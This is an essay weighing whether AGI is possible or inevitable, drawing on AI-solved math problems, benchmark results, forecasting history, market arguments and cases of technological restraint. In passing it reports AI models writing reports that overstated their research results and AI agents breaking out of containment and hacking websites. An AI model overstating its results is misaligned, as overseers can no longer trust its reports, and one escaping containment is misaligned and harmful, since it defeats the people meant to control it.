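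3-SAT, a problem in NP, is to decide whether n statements can each be made true or false so that every condition on a list is met. A typical condition is "A is true or B is true or C is false". Checking one combination of truths and falsehoods is easy, but there are 2^n combinations. 3-SAT is *NP-complete*, which means a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for 3-SAT, and Quanta Magazine reported in December 2026 that P versus NP remained unresolved.

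People have also failed to prove that no fast method exists. The complexity theorist Michael Sipser, who worked on such a proof in the 1980s, compared it to going into the wilderness with "no road map", according to Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023). Most researchers still believe that P and NP differ, and Xataka's *La IA ha encontrado nuevas pistas para uno de los grandes problemas* reports that Aaronson put his own confidence at 96 percent. One justification is that the two failures don't count equally, because the searches had different chances of success. Thousands of people in different fields need fast methods for particular NP-complete problems, and any one of them could have stumbled on a method that worked for all such problems. A proof that no method works has to cover every possible algorithm, so people could easily fail to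 find one even if it exists.

A recent result weakens that justification somewhat. The computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that for some δ > 0 no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem with n statements in fewer than about 2^(δn) steps. The hypothesis was widely believed and hundreds of papers relied on it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI disproved it with an algorithm that, for every δ > 0, takes fewer than 2^(δn) steps once n is large enough. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that the algorithm is not fast in the sense P requires, so P versus NP stays open. For example, a method that took 2^√n steps would also refute the hypothesis, yet with 10,000 statements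 it would need 2^100 steps, or about 10^30.

The experts had disagreed about what the failure to find such an algorithm meant. According to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*, Paturi was surprised, but Ryan Williams of MIT, who had doubted the hypothesis for years, felt vindicated. The article adds that Anthropic's model also disproved the hypothesis.

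In a related problem, the long failure to find a shortcut correctly indicated that none exists. The determinant of a two-by-two matrix with rows a, b and c, d is ad − bc, and its *permanent* is ad + bc. For larger matrices, too, the two differ only in the signs of their terms. A 13-by-13 matrix gives more than six billion terms, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, but a well-known shortcut computes the determinant quickly. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no such shortcut exists for the permanent, a statement mathematicians abbreviate as VP ≠ VNP. Anthropic and OpenAI both proved the conjecture on 23 November 2026.

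The proofs leave room for methods much faster than the best one known. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives Anthropic's lower bound as exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)). Since n^c equals exp(c log n), this bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, but it is still far below the roughly 2^n steps that the best known method takes. The proofs therefore show that people failed to find a polynomial-time method because none exists, but they don't show whether people should have found one much faster than 2^n.

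A problem's fame is also an unreliable measure of how hard people have tried to solve it. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's model had proved a weaker result about the permanent, that computing it takes at least about n² log log n operations. The previous lower bound, n², had stood for decades. In the comments under Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, two readers pointed out that the proof used techniques known for decades, and one thought that almost any specialist would have found something similar if asked. Aaronson replied that this made it even stranger that the bound had not improved on such a famous problem. If the readers are right, the bound had stood mainly because few people had tried to improve it in that way.

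Most experts were right about one open question in quantum computing and wrong about another. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture that would rule out a certain class of large speed-ups from quantum computers. Most experts already doubted that such speed-ups existed, and Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that they were right. A month earlier, an AI-generated proof had answered another question he helped to pose, whether a quantum computer with the right source of yes-or-no answers could efficiently carry out any quantum operation. The proof showed that it could, though most experts had expected otherwise.

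### Problems that AI systems failed to solve

People had looked for some algorithms for decades before AI systems found them within months. A failed search, whether by people or by an AI system, is therefore evidence about the searcher's ability as well as about whether the thing exists.

At the start of August 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had made advances on ten mathematical problems. Willison (2026) reports that the company spent less than $2,000 on computing for each, and notes that it did not disclose how many other problems it had tried at that price. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success and had solved none of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. Brown added that it had not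 spent much on any of them.

About a month later, OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Millennium problem on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The model showed that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time, at least if a smooth outside force acts on it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, estimates that the computing cost 15 million dollars or more, and says the solution built on an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The absence of a solved Millennium problem in August was thus weak evidence about what such models could do with several thousand times the money and a promising human idea to start from.

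In October OpenAI reported that its model had solved 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it was given, or about 9 percent. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not publish which problems the model had failed to solve. Without that list, outsiders cannot tell whether the unsolved problems have something in common, such as a need for entirely new concepts, or are just harder problems of the same kinds as the solved ones. The average solution took computing equivalent to about three hours of reasoning by a public model, so the model might solve many of the other 3,600 if it ran longer.

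An OpenAI researcher also used 400 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, without arriving at a realistic quantum theory of gravity, which physicists have sought for most of a century, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* The failure shows that the model could not produce such a theory in that attempt. But the theory may need experimental results that nobody has, in which case a much more capable system would fail too.

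### Tests of what a model can do

A test can avoid this ambiguity if people already know that the task is possible, as they did with ARC-AGI-3. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, while the leading models scored under 1 percent. A model that could explore an unfamiliar environment as well as an ordinary person would almost certainly have done better. The scores were therefore strong evidence that the models of March 2026 lacked this ability, at least in the foundation's setup.

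The failed tests in March were very weak evidence about later models. By November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anyone who concluded in March that language models could never master such environments was proved wrong within eight months. The thirty-point difference between the setups also shows that a score depends on both the model and the software around it. Landgrebe and Smith's warning that a flawed benchmark cannot establish that a machine has an ability applies for the same reason to claims that it lacks one.

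Epoch AI set a harder task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent an AI training method as good as one that human researchers had recently devised, which the models had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both wrote reports that overstated their results.

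This is good evidence that the two models could not yet do such research on their own. The human method proved that a solution existed, and the budget allowed a serious attempt. But the evidence comes from one task, and a research team that supervised the models closely might have got more out of them. It also doesn't conflict with METR's finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, since a tool can save researchers a great deal of time without being able to replace them.

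Epoch AI also tested two newer models, which did better but did not fully solve the task. These models already knew of the human method, so their improvement may reflect what they had read and is poor evidence that they had become more inventive. Their failure is more informative than that of the older models, because they fell short even with this large hint.

Findings about the limits of AI in mathematics have gone out of date quickly. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* recounts that in 2021 OpenAI's researchers celebrated when a model scored 55 percent on a set of school problems, slightly below the 60 percent scored by a group of children aged nine to twelve. Two years later the company's best model passed the same test easily. In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt judged that the models of the time could solve problems at about contest level. Alberto's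 *The Month AI Conquered Math* (2026) says this assessment was obsolete by May, when an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane.

In February 2026 mathematicians gave AI systems a week to solve ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof. Howlett (2026) reported in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that the immediate verdict was that AI was "not about to replace mathematicians". In a later round with new problems, at least one AI system answered six or seven of the ten essentially correctly, according to Scientific American, though the models also produced a lot of rubbish that people had to sort through.

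Litt's judgement and the February verdict were reasonable descriptions of the models available at the time, but wrong as forecasts. We also tend to remember the tests that AI systems went on to pass. Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI progress, because a computer can check the answers and a model can learn from its mistakes. Fast progress in mathematics does not show that other abilities, such as continual learning, will come as quickly.

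### Whether warning signs must come first

In a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argued against dismissing AGI for now on the assumption that there will be plenty of warning before it arrives. He began with an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke drift into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of those who sat alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with only 10 percent of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets everybody know that everybody else has heard it too, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He thought no event would do this for AGI before it was too late to prepare.

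Yudkowsky also argued that even the people closest to a breakthrough may not see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for another fifty years, and two years later the brothers flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was about 90 percent sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and in 1942 he supervised the first one. These cases show that an invention can arrive soon after its own inventors have doubted it, but not how often this happens, because Yudkowsky picked them for their outcomes. Inventors can also be too confident, as those who tried to build perpetual motion machines were.

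Yudkowsky recounts asking several experts on a conference panel, who had said AGI was decades away, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one predicted that no program would reach 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where readers need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The forecast barely held, as programs reached about 90 percent in the summer of 2019. If experts hesitate to say what AI will be unable to do in two years, their failure to see AGI approaching is weak evidence that it won't arrive in the next ten.

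Scores on difficult tests can also give little warning for a mathematical reason. Suppose an AI system has to complete twenty steps in a row and each step succeeds independently with probability s, so its chance of finishing is s^20. At 80 percent per step, it finishes about 1 percent of the time. At 90 percent it finishes 12 percent of the time, at 95 percent 36 percent, and at 99 percent 82 percent. A system that scores near zero may therefore need only to become somewhat more reliable at each step to finish often. Testers can get earlier warning by measuring the separate steps, but only if they know what the steps are.

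According to Aaronson, the warning signs have arrived. He recalls that twenty years ago he and his colleagues dismissed the idea of a machine taking over the world without warning. They expected to see AI agents break out of containment and hack websites first, and AI systems solve Millennium problems, and said they would start to worry then. Both happened in 2026. Aaronson complains that many sceptics now call these events unsurprising and name some further feat that would change their minds.

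This largely supports Yudkowsky's claim that no sign would produce general agreement, since people still disagree after seeing the signs that Aaronson describes. But some of the rethinking is legitimate. In 2023 the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, whether an AI system that won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be AGI. Sanderson expected it to be one more benchmark, with no moment of revelation. In *Grant Sanderson*, Patel concedes that Sanderson was right, because AI systems reached gold-medal level and still could not do most people's jobs.

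Some signs are visible only to insiders. On 25 November 2026, Aaronson wrote on his blog that he was "virtually certain", from several reliable sources, that AI laboratories were withholding major discoveries in cryptography. Ten days later, OpenAI and Anthropic announced the weaknesses in cryptography (Ya Libnan, *AI's assault on the impossible*, 2026). Aaronson's readers had some warning, but they had to take his word for it.

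### The argument from calm markets

Investors have money at stake, so one might expect them to notice if AGI was close. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish developed this argument in *AGI and the EMH* (2023), where the initials stand for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. They looked at interest rates instead of share prices, because a standard formula connects those rates with expectations about the future:

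r = ρ + σg.

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, g is the expected growth of consumption, and σ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer. The term ρ measures how much people discount the future, including for the chance that they will not live to see it.

If ρ is 1 percent and σ is 1, growth of 2 percent a year implies an interest rate of 3 percent. Growth of 30 percent a year from advanced AI would imply a rate of 31 percent, since people who expect to be rich soon have little reason to save. If people instead thought AI had a 10 percent chance each year of killing everyone, ρ would rise by about 10 percentage points, because they would have less reason to save for a future they might not see. Long-term rates should therefore be high if investors expect either outcome. In 2023 they were low, and Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that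 markets did not expect either outcome within thirty years.

The argument is ingenious and gives fair evidence of what investors believed, but how much it reveals about AI depends on whether investors would have known if AGI was near. They were slow to react to Covid-19, though they had far more experience of epidemics than they have of AGI. The S&P 500 reached a record high on 19 February 2020, almost four weeks after China locked down Wuhan, and then lost about a third of its value in five weeks. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish acknowledged that the market might be wrong about AI, in which case anyone who knew better could profit by betting on higher interest rates.

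Interest rates would also not reflect some kinds of AGI. A system that cost more to run than the people it replaced, or a cheap one that governments kept out of most workplaces, would meet many definitions of AGI without producing growth of 30 percent a year. The argument is also about the next thirty years, so it has no bearing on whether AGI is possible.

A later study, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examined US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields tended to fall, whereas the formula predicts that they would rise if investors had come to expect explosive growth or catastrophe. The releases may instead have made investors think these extremes were less likely, or led them to expect less growth. There were too few releases, and too much other news affecting bonds, to tell which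 explanation is right.

### How forecasts have fared

The best-known early forecasts of AGI were much too optimistic. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Forecasts about particular jobs have also been too optimistic. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the work within five years, but hospitals still employ them.

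More recent forecasts of test scores have often been too pessimistic. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict how well AI systems would do on several benchmarks a year later. They predicted a score of 12.7 percent on competition mathematics problems, and the best model scored 50.3 percent. But they were slightly too optimistic about recognizing images altered to deceive the program, predicting 70.4 percent when the best result was 66.6 percent.

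These errors do not justify a simple correction, such as always expecting AI sooner than forecasters do. Simon and Hinton predicted that machines would replace people at whole jobs, which involve many tasks and often the physical world. Steinhardt's forecasters predicted scores on tests that researchers were trying to beat. Someone who expects machines to do whole jobs soon because test scores are rising quickly may therefore repeat Simon's mistake. Citing that mistake to predict slow progress on next year's tests could lead to the same underestimate that Steinhardt's forecasters made.

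In surveys, AI researchers give unstable estimates of when AGI will arrive. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the combined answer did not reach 50% until 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. The 69-year gap between answers to such similar questions suggests that most of the researchers had no settled estimate, so neither date is a strong reason to expect AGI by a particular year or to rule it out before then.

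## Whether a system that can be built must eventually be built

Researchers who disagree about when AGI will arrive often agree that it will arrive eventually. Some think it must, because if AGI is possible and people keep trying, somebody is bound to succeed. There is a serious idea behind this argument, but Guerzhoy notes that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable. Inferring that AGI is inevitable because it is possible is the opposite error to inferring that it is impossible because nobody has built it yet.

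### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009) conjectures in *The Future of Humanity* that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development efforts "effectively cease". He counts a technology as possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

The conjecture is about capabilities, not particular machines. Matthijs Maas mentions nuclear-powered aircraft in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on technologies that people delayed or gave up. Governments dropped these aircraft because of the cost and the danger. This does not refute the conjecture, because bombers gained the same long range by refuelling in the air. Likewise, the conjecture does not imply that language models will ever become AGI, only that people will achieve the capabilities of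 AGI by some route if one exists.

Bostrom's reason is that neglected technologies become easier to develop as instruments and general knowledge improve, until even a tiny effort is enough. Decisions about research funding would then affect when people get a capability, but not whether they do.

The conjecture assumes that research continues, which a war or the collapse of civilisation could prevent. It also assumes that people can achieve any possible capability if they work on it long enough, and that somebody always has both the incentive and the freedom to develop what has become feasible, so no ban or loss of interest lasts forever. Bostrom acknowledges that the conjecture could fail on either of the last two points, and that research might stop first. He adds that people can find the general idea plausible without thinking it strictly true. If AGI is impossible, the conjecture does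 not apply to it.

### When small chances add up to certainty

A common argument for inevitability is that anything with some chance of happening each year will happen if we wait long enough. This is correct if the chance stays the same. An event with an independent 1 percent chance each year has a probability of

1 − 0.99ⁿ

of happening within n years, which is 63 percent for a century and 99.996 percent for a thousand years.

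But suppose the annual chance starts at 1 percent and falls steadily, halving every ten years. The probability that the event ever happens is then only about 14 percent, and almost all of that falls within the first fifty years.

In general, let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be the independent chances of success in each year. The probability that success never comes is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

If every chance is below 1, this product is zero exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … grows without limit. Since 1 − p is never more than e^(−p), the probability of n failures in a row is at most e^(−(p₁ + … + pₙ)), which shrinks to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum approaches a finite limit, the later chances are too small to bring the product down to zero.

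If the yearly chance of success shrinks toward zero, whether success is certain in the long run depends on how fast it shrinks. With yearly chances of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the probability of n failures in a row is 1/(n + 1), so success is certain eventually. With chances of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the probability of ever succeeding is only one half. Davidson's basic model resembles the first series, since the chance of success after n failures is 1/(X + n) for a constant X. AGI therefore always arrives eventually in that model, but this follows from the formula he chose rather than from the history of AI.

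Even a constant yearly chance of building AGI guarantees success only if people never stop trying. Suppose that each year there is a 1 percent chance that somebody builds AGI and a 0.5 percent chance that a disaster or a lasting ban ends the work for good. The probability that AGI comes first is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.005), or two in three. Confidence that AGI will be built also can't exceed confidence that it is possible, so someone who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it is impossible can't be more than 80 percent confident that anyone will ever build it.

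### The case that somebody will build it

People who think AGI is inevitable therefore need a reason to expect the chance of its being built each year to stay high. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) give the boldest argument, in *The future of AI is already written*. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, whose arrival barriers can only delay.

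Their first piece of evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both discovered the method that smelters now use to make aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and his colleagues conclude that inventions follow quickly once the earlier inventions they depend on exist. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

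These cases are good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable. If Bell had given up, we would still have had telephones. But nobody was trying to stop the telephone, so we can't learn from its history what happens when governments or the public resist an invention. Inventions also don't always come quickly. Maas points out that people had been weaving for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds up the loom, appeared in 1733. He adds that neural networks may have arrived decades late because early computers suited a rival approach.

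The economic part of the argument is stronger. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity in almost every kind of work, so that any country that refuses it will fall far behind. Governments have often failed to hold back technologies with such large advantages. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption but gave up within five years as the software spread over the internet.

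The number of possible builders matters too. If twenty developers could build AGI and each independently had a 90 percent chance of choosing not to, the chance that all twenty would refrain is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. If falling costs raised the number of developers to a hundred, the chance would be about 1 in 38,000. However, their choices would not be independent. A law, a shortage of chips or a frightening accident could stop many of them at once, and one company's success could draw the others in.

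Some people rely on long-run trends instead. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's view that each technology improves rapidly and then levels off, but a better one replaces it, so overall progress stays exponential. His critic Theodore Modis replies that overall progress eventually levels off too. But in 2005 Modis fitted a levelling-off curve to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72 percent, whereas about 92 percent of Americans now use the internet. Several curves can fit the same past data and give different forecasts, so the trend alone cannot show that AGI must arrive.

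### Technologies that people held back

Human cloning is a well-documented case of a failed claim of inevitability. In 1996, after 277 attempts, scientists in Edinburgh produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Karpf's *The Myth of Technological Inevitability* collects the predictions that followed. In 1998 the physicist Richard Seed announced that cloning people was inevitable and that if he didn't do it, someone else would. *Wired*'s February 2001 cover story predicted that somebody would clone a human within twelve months. The head of one biotechnology company told the magazine that it was "too bloody easy", so it had probably happened already.

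Nobody has shown that a cloned baby has ever been born. The company Clonaid had claimed 14 by 2004 but did not allow independent tests, according to STAT's *Cloning humans is technically possible. It's curious no one has tried* (2020). The law is only part of the explanation. McCook's *UN bans reproductive cloning* reports that the United Nations text on cloning was not binding, and the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning* notes that the United States has no federal law against reproductive cloning. In *‘A real mystery’* (2020), the law professor Henry Greely wrote that he was puzzled that no one had announced an attempt, given that scientists had had solid proof for nearly seven years that they could clone human embryos and that many countries had never banned cloning babies.

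Difficulty may explain some of this, since Scientific American's *Cloning of a Human* reports that the process has proved much harder in people than in other mammals. Karpf emphasises that a lone rebel can't clone a person without a laboratory, money and a team of colleagues, who would all be risking their careers. There was also little to gain, because hardly anyone needs a clone.

Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like a counterexample. They reply that it would take decades or centuries to give anybody a competitive advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. This is reasonable, but it weakens their thesis from the claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies whatever it chooses to the narrower claim that nobody can prevent technologies that bring large and quick advantages. Like cloning, AI needs laboratories,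 money and skilled teams, which governments can regulate. But companies can sell each improved system on the way to AGI, whereas a half-successful attempt to clone a baby would be a tragedy.

The gains from nuclear power were larger, and many countries still held it back. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that the countries concerned gave up 1 to 10 billion dollars and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. Local protests grew into national movements, and accidents served as warnings. Germany decided in 2011 to close its plants. AI resembles nuclear power in that developers train the largest models in huge data centres, which are hard to hide and easy for local people to oppose. But Barnett and colleagues point out that countries without reactors could burn coal or gas instead, while AGI would have no substitute.

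Nuclear power also shows how much prevention requires. Germany's decision kept reactors out of Germany, but they still exist elsewhere. Maas reports that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered, yet nuclear weapons exist. Restraint that works in most countries may greatly reduce the harm a technology does, but everyone who could build AGI would have to fail or refrain for it never to exist.

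Geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, is a better test of whether a large incentive is always enough to get a technology built. AI Impacts estimates that it would be worth 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year by the middle of the century, yet opposition from scientists and environmental groups has delayed even the preliminary experiments. Like advanced AI, it could affect everyone on Earth, including people who never agreed to it. But the whole world would share the benefits of a cooler climate, so no company could collect much of their value. A company that owned AGI could charge for its work.

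So none of the three is a close match. Maas thinks that several conditions that helped restraint in the past are weaker or missing for AI, including public aversion, control by a single institution, and a long period of development with no profitable uses. He also warns that restraint looks rarer in history than it was, because weapons that were built are much better known than those that weren't. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though he says that many need much more analysis. Such cases can show that restraint is possible, but not how often it succeeds, because nobody has a complete list of the technologies that people tried to stop.

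Humanity's ability to restrain a technology may change. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit raises this objection to Mechanize's argument in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*. Kulveit concedes that humanity does not coordinate well at present, but thinks it may learn to. If it does, it could choose which technologies to develop. This is a hope rather than a forecast, but anyone who calls AGI inevitable has to rule it out.

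### "Need not", "cannot" and "will not"

Ten rolls of a die need not include a six, but they can, and there is an 84 percent chance that they will. The same distinction applies to AGI. Let M stand for "somebody builds AGI at some time", and let ◇ mean "it is possible that" and □ "it is necessary that". Then

- "AGI need not exist" is ¬□M, which means that at least one possible course of events contains no AGI.
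- "AGI will not exist" is ¬M, a forecast about the actual course of events.
- "AGI cannot exist" is ¬◇M, which means that no possible course of events contains it.

The claim that AGI cannot exist implies that it will not exist, which in turn implies that it need not exist, but neither implication holds in reverse. Someone can think AGI is possible and 95 percent likely to arrive this century, yet still believe that a treaty, a war or a long loss of interest could prevent it. This person accepts that AGI need not exist but rejects the other two claims. Cloning and geoengineering support only the claim that a feasible technology need not appear on schedule. Citing them to show that AGI will never exist would repeat the mistake of Seed and *Wired* in the opposite direction.

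"Inevitable" can also mean "I can't prevent it". An engineer may be right that somebody else will build AGI anyway, since one resignation would change little. But it does not follow that engineers are powerless together, just as voters collectively decide a large election even though no single vote is likely to decide it.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of AGI can help make itself true by influencing the people who might build it. According to Fisher and Severini, a company that expects its rivals to build AGI soon has a reason to hurry, because arriving first would be worth a great deal. Its rivals see it hurrying and do the same. They argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

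Suppose that companies will race to build AGI by some date if the published forecast of success is above 50 percent, and won't otherwise. The chance of success is 90 percent with a race and 10 percent without one. A forecaster who publishes 90 percent will be right, but so would one who published 10 percent. The fact that one forecast was right therefore doesn't show that the other would have been wrong.

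Forecasts can also defeat themselves. A high forecast might frighten governments into enforcing a ban, as those who propose banning superintelligence hope. The chance that the system gets built might then be 10 percent after a high forecast and 90 percent after a low one, so no published figure could be correct. Seed may have had this effect when he announced that he would clone a person before any law could stop him, which helped start the public debate over whether to ban human cloning.

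For this reason, critics pay attention to who is calling AGI inevitable. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that humanity learned to melt sand and make it into chips, and ended up with AI. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) argues that this description makes a series of human decisions look like a natural process. Karpf thinks claims of inevitability change the question from whether people should build something to when they will. Barnett and colleagues end their essay by inviting software engineers to join Mechanize and "help accelerate the inevitable".

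A forecaster's financial interest is a reason to check the forecast, but it doesn't make the forecast false. Belief in the forecast also cannot make an impossible machine possible, however much money and work that belief attracts.

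## Who has to prove what when a decision cannot wait

Governments have to decide what to do about advanced AI before anybody knows whether it is possible or when it might arrive. Waiting for better evidence is also a decision, because it leaves companies free to keep building. People arguing about such decisions often say the other side has the burden of proof, but they may mean different things by it.

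The burden of proof in an argument is the duty to give reasons first. For a belief, it is the amount of evidence that would justify a given degree of confidence. In a decision, it determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. American law makes a company show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, so a drug with inconclusive evidence stays off the market. A regulator who wants to ban a type of ladder has to show that it is dangerous, and the ladder can be sold until then.

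Russell's teapot is about the burden of proof in an argument, and Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis is mainly about the burden of proof for believing a claim. Neither determines who should bear the risk of being wrong when a decision has to be made under uncertainty.

### Acting on something unlikely

Suppose an official thinks there is a 2 percent chance that, within ten years, somebody will use an AI system far beyond today's to shut down the country's power grid. The damage would come to 100 billion dollars, but spending 0.5 billion now on backup controls would reduce it to 40 billion. The expected losses are

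- without the controls, 0.02 × 100 = 2 billion dollars;
- with the controls, 0.5 + 0.02 × 40 = 1.3 billion dollars.

The official should buy the controls while remaining 98 percent sure that nobody will need them. In general, if p is the chance of the attack, a precaution that costs C and reduces the damage from L₀ to L₁ is worth buying when

p > C / (L₀ − L₁).

The threshold here is 0.5/60, or about 0.8 percent. Someone who put the chance at 1 in 1,000 should not buy the controls, and the official should not pay 5 billion dollars for them. Greater possible damage lowers the threshold, but it doesn't make the attack more likely, so it is no reason to raise p.

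Critics of proposals to restrict AI sometimes confuse belief with decision. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to ban *superintelligence*, which roughly means AI that exceeds human abilities in most areas. Townhall's *Bernie Sanders Is Set to Declare AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) objects that uncertainty "isn't evidence of catastrophe", and that acting on a forecast of extinction means claiming to know the future. The first point is correct, but the second is not, since the official in the example acts on a 2 percent chance without claiming to know the future. The article also objects that a moratorium on data centres, which Sanders supports, could cause a recession. This is a proper objection because it concerns C. But a few lines later the article calls this possibility "a very real recession", while still treating extinction as hypothetical.

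### Arguments from mere possibility

The calculation needs a probability, and there may be no good way to estimate one for a machine that nobody has built. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005) discusses this problem in nanotechnology, the engineering of very small devices. Critics feared that tiny robots would replicate themselves and displace humanity, while enthusiasts hoped that devices in the blood would clear blocked arteries. Hansson calls such cases "great uncertainty" because, as well as the probabilities, people may not know what their options are, what those options could lead to, which experts to trust or how to value the outcomes. He noticed that each camp saw the uncertainty in the other's predictions and played it down in its own.

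Both camps relied on what Hansson calls *mere possibility arguments*. The negative version runs as follows:

1. A can lead to B.
2. B should not happen.
3. So A should not happen.

In the positive version, B is something good, and the conclusion is that A should happen.

Such arguments are sometimes sound. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Somebody warns him that it may be loaded. There is no reason to believe that it is, but he should still put it down. Hansson finds a similar argument much less persuasive when it is used to say that research on drug-carrying nanodevices should stop because the devices might prove toxic after years of use. The devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments, whereas the visitor gains almost nothing by pulling the trigger.

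Mere possibility arguments are troublesome because people can produce an unlimited number of them. Almost any action could start a quarrel that eventually leads to a war, and so could doing nothing. A possibility that applies equally to every option gives no reason to choose between them, so Hansson would usually leave it out. He warns against considering only the possibilities somebody happens to have mentioned, or only those that support a view one already holds. He proposes two tests to avoid these mistakes.

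An argument fails the *test of alternative effects* if A could just as plausibly lead to an opposite result that matters at least as much. One of Hansson's examples is the fear that nanotechnology will produce brain implants for controlling people's behaviour. The same technology might let disabled people move and feel their limbs again. If this good result is at least as plausible and important as the bad one, the argument against nanotechnology fails, though this alone does not show that anyone should go ahead with it.

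The *test of alternative causes* is to check whether a similar result is just as plausible without the supposed cause. Some people opposed nanotechnology on the grounds that it would widen the gap between those with access to it and those without. Hansson replies that any useful new technology could do the same, including whatever would receive the money instead. He also applies the test to hoped-for benefits. Nanotechnology might provide a cheap way to remove salt from seawater, but so might biotechnology. Without a credible outline of a solution, this possibility is a reason to fund research in general rather than nanotechnology in particular.

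The tests depend on judgements of plausibility. Hansson treats two possibilities as equal if nobody can tell which is more plausible, and this would let an opponent cancel any warning by inventing a possible benefit. The visitor could reply that the click of the trigger might wake a sleeping guard just in time to put out a fire. We dismiss this because we know that guns kill people far more often than they prevent fires. The pistol argument therefore relies on what everybody knows about pistols, as well as on a possibility. Similarly, anyone who applies the tests to AI needs some evidence about what AI can do. Grades such as Betz's can help by separating verified possibilities from those that have only been described.

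### Applying the tests to advanced AI

Hansson's article does not discuss AI. The application that follows is not his, and he might disagree with it.

One argument against developing superintelligence appears in a press release reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. In it, Casar cites experts who warn that superintelligence, "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI", could kill countless people.

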